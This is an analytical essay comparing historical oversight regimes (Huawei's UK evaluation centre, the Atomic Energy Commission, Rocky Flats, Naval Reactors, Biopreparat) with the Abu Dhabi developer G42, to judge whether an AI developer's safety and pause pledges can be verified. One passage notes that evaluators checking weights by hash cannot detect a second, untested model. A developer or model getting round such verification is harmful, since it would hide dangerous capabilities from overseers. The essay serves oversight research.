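In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire, at its own expense, where British staff with security clearances examined its products and source code. Since 2014 a board has overseen the centre, and its members include Huawei executives and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Outside auditors check each year whether the centre is independent enough of Huawei, which pays for it.

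At first, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18. In 2019 the board found no material progress on the problems it had raised and advised that future Huawei products would be difficult to manage safely until the company fixed its underlying engineering.

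Much of this was sloppy work. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, across four versions, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

More basically, the inspectors could not be sure they were reading the code used in the equipment. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that the equipment runs. If inspectors compile the same source code in the same way, they should get a file identical to the one on the equipment. With Huawei's products they often could not produce a match, so finding no flaws in the source code did not show that the equipment in British networks had none.

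DW reported that the defects could be exploited by "a range of actors", but that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, overstated this finding when he said the 2019 report attested that the company's equipment had no backdoors, or hidden ways in (Huawei 2019). Officials had said only that the known defects did not look deliberate, and inspectors who can't match the code to the equipment can't rule out a backdoor. Guo had a stronger point when he said that Huawei lets authorities review its source code, since few of its competitors had accepted anything so intrusive.

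Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* reported that the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted whether the company could do it. In its 2020 report, the board found limited progress but stressed that its limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before.

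The inspectors could only advise, and the government was slow to turn their findings into a ban. In January 2020 it limited Huawei's share of new 5G networks. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. New American sanctions prompted the July decision because they would have forced Huawei to replace familiar chips with ones that British experts might not be able to vet. Years of critical reports had less immediate effect than these sanctions, though the reports had probably made ministers less willing to trust Huawei.

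### Which cases people remember

Exposed deceptions are more likely to become famous than kept promises, so case histories make security-linked companies look worse than they are. Suppose 100 such companies give assurances and 10 of them lie. If half of the lies become famous but only 2% of the honest assurances do, there will be five famous lies and about two famous kept promises. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that most of these companies lie.

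There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody can count deceptions that are still secret. A historian writing in 1990 might well have listed Crypto AG among the companies that kept their word. A company can also have a secret arrangement with the state without a security official in charge. Reuters reported in 2013 that RSA, a private American security company, had taken $10 million from the National Security Agency to make a flawed method of generating random numbers the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

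The 2020 Defence Companies Index from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, covered 134 of the world's largest defence companies, in 38 countries, rather than only those involved in scandals. Researchers graded each company from A to F on what it published about ten areas of corruption risk, including conflicts of interest and the use of middlemen. Nearly three-quarters showed little or no commitment to tackling corruption.

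State-owned companies had to answer extra questions, such as who holds the voting rights and how the state chooses directors. They tended to score poorly, although many are in countries where companies of any kind publish little. Leonardo, which is about 30% owned by the Italian finance ministry, was an exception and reached band A, so a large state shareholding does not rule out openness. G42 has not published a full list of its shareholders and would do poorly on the question about voting rights.

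Like SaferAI's scores for AI safety frameworks, the index measures what companies publish, not how they behave.

### Access and the power to act

The outsiders in the three case histories differed in what they could inspect and in what they could do about their suspicions.

| Company | What outsiders could inspect | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The machines and their output | Customers and the Swiss authorities | Many customers stayed; Swiss intelligence kept the secret |
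| DarkMatter | Its certificates and audit results, but not its hacking | Mozilla, without needing proof | Refused to trust it |
| Huawei | Source code, under a board that included intelligence officials | The British government, on the inspectors' advice | Kept the equipment for years, then ordered its removal from 5G networks |

Huawei's inspectors had by far the best access. They found serious problems and reported them publicly within a few years, without needing a leak or a criminal case. Mozilla saw much less, but it could refuse DarkMatter on suspicion without losing much. Crypto AG's customers could also have left on suspicion, but they would have had to replace their machines without being sure that the next supplier was any better.

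Like Mozilla, the US Commerce Department can act without proving that a company broke a promise, since it can simply let G42's chip permission lapse. But Mozilla's policy required it to consider only its users' safety, while the Commerce Department also has to consider investment and foreign policy. Mozilla could also remove its trust in a company from every up-to-date copy of Firefox, whereas nobody could take back a model that G42 had already given to a security service.

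DarkMatter's audits covered certificates but not the owner's other business, and an audit of G42's safety framework would have the same omission. Thayer dealt with this by refusing to treat companies with the same owner as independent. Someone assessing G42's promises could likewise refuse to treat G42 as independent of Tahnoon's other companies.

Evaluators would also face a version of the Huawei inspectors' problem, because the model they test may not be the one the company uses. G42 plans to monitor its chips closely, but that would not establish which model is running on them. Evaluators could confirm that the weights in a data centre are the ones they tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. They would have to compute the hash there themselves, and they could not use it to detect a second model on a computer they had never seen.

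## Officials who both ran and policed dangerous programmes

Governments have often put the same officials in charge of running a dangerous programme and keeping it safe, which creates a conflict like the one Sheikh Tahnoon faces at G42. The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power, nuclear weapons plants and naval reactors, and only the naval reactors have a good record. The Soviet Union used a similar arrangement to break a treaty secretly. All of these analogies are limited because a reactor that overheats has failed, whereas an AI model that is very good at hacking may be doing what its owner wanted.

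### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. A 1954 law also required it to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) says these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. Walker and Wellock were historians at the regulator that later replaced the AEC, so they had some reason to favour separating the jobs, but the events they describe support their conclusion.

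The AEC's leaders cared about safety because they knew one bad accident could destroy the industry, but they also feared that strict rules would scare companies away. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The conflict soon affected a licensing decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its panel of outside safety experts. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

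A more serious dispute concerned emergency cooling. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors so large that the containment building might not hold if the core melted. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the system that would flood an overheating core with water, and engineers had very little experience of how it would work. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but it diverted money from the project to fast breeder reactors, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

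In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water, but about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the methods that the AEC used to predict what would happen in an accident, although they did not prove that the emergency systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

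The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities wanted licences faster, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder. In June 1971 the AEC announced interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules would still force some plants to run at lower temperatures. But news of the results got out, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its critics' doubts. The AEC adopted new requirements in December 1973, after two years of public hearings.

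The AEC's regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously, but the commissioners above them decided on safety rules, research budgets and how hard to push the industry's growth. When these conflicted, the commissioners sacrificed safety research.

### The split of 1974

In June 1974 a Senate committee backed a bill to break up the AEC, partly because of growing criticism of "a basic conflict" between regulating nuclear power and promoting it (Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974)). The bill was also meant to bring together the government's scattered energy research during an energy crisis.

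President Ford signed the act in October 1974, and the AEC's two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over policing commercial reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons programme, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The original bill would have left the regulator dependent on research by the promotional agency or outside contractors, so the senators gave it its own research staff. They also barred anyone who had been an active-duty military officer in the previous five years from heading the research agency. A similar rule for AI developers that also covered security officials would disqualify Tahnoon from chairing G42.

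However, the new regulator could not license the research agency's own nuclear work, including weapons. The senators relied instead on an assistant administrator inside the agency to inspect and audit the rest of the agency. The split therefore dealt with the conflict of interest in commercial power but left it in place at the weapons plants.

Separating the two roles isn't necessarily permanent either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and the next month he became the first president to fire a sitting commissioner, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

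### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats Plant, northwest of Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Private contractors ran it under the supervision of the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. After a fire in 1969, two outside scientists found plutonium beyond the plant's boundary, and their work alerted much of the public to the danger, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group.

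The Department of Energy resisted outside rules for years. In 1983 it claimed that the plant was completely exempt from the federal hazardous waste law, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. It conceded in 1986 that the law covered some of the waste, but kept claiming exemptions for the rest until a judge ruled against it in 1990. This history comes from the report of Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which noted that the department had never asked the president for an exemption. Asking for one would have meant admitting that the law applied.

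Workers had mixed some of the waste with cement and stacked the blocks in a parking lot, where they crumbled for three years and washed into the soil. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, officials often refused to tell the public about hazards at the plant, saying the records were classified.

The department knew about many of these problems. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the department's own December 1988 report listed 32 new safety problems and called the plant's groundwater contamination the greatest environmental hazard at any of its facilities. So the department's oversight failed less in detecting problems than in punishing contractors for them. Buffer (2003) explains in *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* that the contractors' profits depended on subjective performance ratings and that the government protected them from most financial risks.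 This was a soft budget of the kind Kornai described, and a contractor had little to fear from contaminating the site if the department was satisfied with production.

On 6 June 1989 FBI agent Jon Lipsky arrived at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. Dozens of investigators from the FBI and the EPA were ready to search the plant (Young (2026), in *Fifty for 150*). They seized 135 boxes of records there, and others took 49 more from the Department of Energy's offices in New Mexico, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. In March 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. It paid a fine of $18.5 million.

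The grand jury accused the department as well as Rockwell of breaking the waste law throughout the 1980s. But *Rocky Flats Raid and Closure*, in A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, points out that prosecutors indicted no individuals. The plant never made weapons parts again, although the end of the Cold War contributed to that as much as the raid did.

The FBI could search Rocky Flats because its agents did not answer to the Energy Secretary. Emirati police seem very unlikely to search a company chaired by their country's national security adviser.

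### An outside board without the power to order

In September 1988, several months before the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check on the weapons plants. The board has up to five members, who are supposed to be experts in nuclear safety. It can inspect plants, demand documents and hold hearings, but it cannot close a plant or fine anyone. It sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must reply publicly and can reject a recommendation but has to explain why. If the board finds an imminent or severe danger, its recommendation also goes to the president.

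The board mostly raises p, the chance of detection, in the condition p × q × S ≥ G. It also makes inaction more embarrassing, because members of Congress and journalists can read what it recommended and how the secretary responded. Punishment has to come from elsewhere, and a 1992 law supplied some by letting states fine federal plants for breaking hazardous waste rules.

But the board depends on the department for access. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff could show the board, and Congress had to strengthen the board's right of access the next year. The board also depends on the president to fill its seats, and in 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum.

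Even so, a body like this would be a big improvement for G42, which seeks external advice only when it thinks it appropriate. It would work less well in Abu Dhabi than in Washington, because Abu Dhabi has no elected legislature that could take up an ignored recommendation. Publishing the findings abroad might partly make up for that, since Microsoft and American export officials could read them.

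### Naval Reactors and its record

Naval Reactors, the office that builds reactors for American warships, largely polices itself. A 1982 executive order, which the U.S. Code keeps in force, puts one director in charge of the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director oversees the design, purchase, testing and maintenance of the reactors, and sets and enforces the safety rules. The outside safety board has no authority over the programme, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval reactor designs only as an adviser.

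American warships have travelled over 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment, according to Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Williams heads the agency that includes Naval Reactors and once served on submarines himself. The Navy has operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years in total, as The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* reports. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

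This is an impressive record, but severe accidents are rare anywhere. If they happen at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of having none in 7,700 reactor-years is

e^(−7,700r).

That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ 7,700, or one accident in roughly 2,600 reactor-years. A higher rate is unlikely. But even at that rate, the 97 reactors that the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) was operating at the end of 2024 would have an accident about every 26 years, which is too often to be considered safe.

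As a rough comparison, large commercial plants in the United States have had one major accident in around 5,000 reactor-years, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. If naval reactors carried the same risk, they would have had about a one in five chance of no major accident in 7,700 reactor-years (e^(−7,700/5,000) ≈ 0.21). Naval reactors are also smaller, which makes them easier to cool. Their record is therefore good evidence that a programme can police itself without disaster, but it does little to show that self-policing works better than an outside regulator.

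Routine pollution gives researchers more to measure. Since 1971 the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). This is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot. In 2025 the Navy tested 1,306 samples of harbour sediment for cobalt-60, the main substance of concern, and found none.

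Mueller and colleagues work for the programme, and its director approved their report. State officials have taken their own measurements, with results consistent with the report's. The EPA's surveys also agreed, but the latest ones the report cites date from 2005.

On land, though, Naval Reactors must clean up contaminated buildings and soil at four research and training sites, according to *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) by GAO, the congressional audit office. Naval Reactors puts its environmental liabilities at $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). Much of this may be the normal cost of dismantling old nuclear facilities, but it makes the programme's claims about its environmental record sound a little too good.

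Two nuclear submarines have also sunk, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, killing all 228 people aboard. The Navy does not blame a reactor accident for either loss. But its investigators thought flooding had probably led to a reactor shutdown on the Thresher, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The programme later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. A rule that protects people from the reactor can endanger them in other ways, and an official responsible for both kinds of danger is well placed to notice this.

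### Why Naval Reactors did better

Williams credits the standards of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than 33 years, until 1982. Rickover interviewed every officer himself and was, in Williams's words, "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". Supporters also credit several features of the office that could survive a change of director. A simple test of each feature is whether a programme that had it has ever failed.

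The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, and neither the Navy Secretary nor the Energy Secretary can end the term without the other's agreement. This makes it easier for the director to refuse either of them. But the rule dates from the end of Rickover's career, so it cannot explain the programme's first three decades. AEC commissioners also had fixed terms, of five years, and still withheld test results.

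**Authority over the whole system.** Naval Reactors controls a reactor from design to disposal, so nobody can blame a fault on another agency. Rickover abandoned the liquid-metal reactor of the submarine USS Seawolf after it had operated at sea, which modestly supports the theory that a single powerful chief can force a halt. He gave up little, though, because he already had a better design. The AEC and the Energy Department also had broad authority over weapons production, but that didn't keep Rocky Flats safe. Great authority also makes a chief hard to police. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for his programme.

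The 1982 order requires a director with technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Headquarters engineers make the major technical decisions, and their representatives work full-time at every shipyard. Their expertise is probably a large advantage over officials who have to take a contractor's word. But technical expertise wasn't enough at the AEC, whose chairman during the cooling dispute, Seaborg, had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

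**Danger to the crew** makes a reactor programme safer only if the people who make the decisions care about the crew. American sailors live a short distance from the reactor, and Rickover said he wanted everything safe enough for his own son to operate. Soviet submariners lived just as close to theirs but had terrible accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak aboard the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to so much radiation that eight men died within weeks.

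**Distance from commanders.** The director of Naval Reactors supplies reactors to the fleet but does not command it, so a commander who wants a ship at sea must persuade someone with a different job. The distance is limited because the director reports to the head of the Navy, who also wants ships at sea. The Energy Department did not command the armed forces either, yet it put weapons production ahead of safety at Rocky Flats.

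Each of these features has therefore existed somewhere without producing safety. They may work only in combination, and one success is not enough to show which were essential. Naval Reactors also has an advantage that its organisation did not create, because the Navy's military and safety aims mostly coincide. A reactor accident could disable a warship, kill a highly trained crew and close some of the 150 or more foreign ports that now welcome American nuclear ships.

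For an AI developer with a security mission, guarding a model's weights serves both safety and the mission, but giving up a useful hacking model for safety's sake would hurt the mission. The example of Naval Reactors therefore offers little reassurance that such a developer would keep a pledge to pause.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest of these cases to a broken pause pledge. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, and was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents when it took effect in 1975. By then it had begun to set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Generals led Biopreparat, the defence ministry directed its weapons work, and the KGB helped keep that work secret. At its height, it employed tens of thousands of people.

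The treaty provided for no inspections, so outsiders had almost no means of detecting a breach. A government that suspected one could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Both p and q were therefore close to zero. The gain from cheating may also have looked large to Soviet officials, some of whom believed that the Americans were cheating too.

Outsiders got their first good clue in 1979, when anthrax accidentally released from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible for years. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. The breach had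 lasted at least 14 years before an insider exposed it, although Biopreparat had thousands of employees who could have done so.

The United States kept its side of the agreement much better, although security officials had run its programme too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the country had little to gain from cheating. Even so, a CIA official kept a small stock of toxin that should have been destroyed. This breach was tiny by comparison, and it became public in 1975 because a Senate committee was able to investigate the CIA.

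Biopreparat, like Crypto AG, hid its tie to the security services, while G42's is public. Nobody has produced evidence that G42 runs a secret weapons programme, and its safety commitments are a company's promises rather than treaty obligations. The comparison is useful because civilian and military work can look alike from outside, both in vaccine plants and in data centres.

### Which features G42 and TII have

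The two Abu Dhabi developers compare as follows with Naval Reactors, on the five features that its supporters credit.

| Feature | Where it was not enough | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fixed term | AEC | None known for Tahnoon, though his position looks secure | None known for Faisal Al Bannai, who oversees it |
| Authority over the whole system | AEC, Rocky Flats, Biopreparat | Probably | Yes, until it releases a model's weights |
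| Technical depth at the top | AEC | No known requirement for the chairman | No known requirement for the overseer |
| Leaders share the danger | Soviet submarines, where the crews shared it | Partly, if a disaster happens in the UAE | Partly, for the same reason |
| Distance from users | Rocky Flats | No, because the chairman is also a security official | Limited, because Al Bannai has chaired a defence group |

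Both developers employ capable engineers, and their leaders may have good technical advice that outsiders cannot see. But the law requires the director of Naval Reactors to have technical expertise, while G42's safety staff advise people who are free to overrule them. The director's term also protects him from two bosses who might want different things, whereas Tahnoon's position rests largely on his family and the president's confidence, and a disagreement with the president could presumably end it.

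In each of the bad outcomes, officials could keep an embarrassing fact, at least for a while, from the people who might have acted on it. Running and policing the same programme does not by itself explain this. The AEC withheld the results of its cooling tests, Rocky Flats classified information about its hazards, and Biopreparat operated under a false identity. Naval Reactors is also secretive about its designs, but it has published figures on its releases since the 1960s and lets states take their own samples from the harbours.

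Neither G42 nor TII has published comparable figures on the dangers of its models. Of the features credited to Naval Reactors, both developers most clearly have authority over their own work, which the AEC, the weapons plants and Biopreparat also had.
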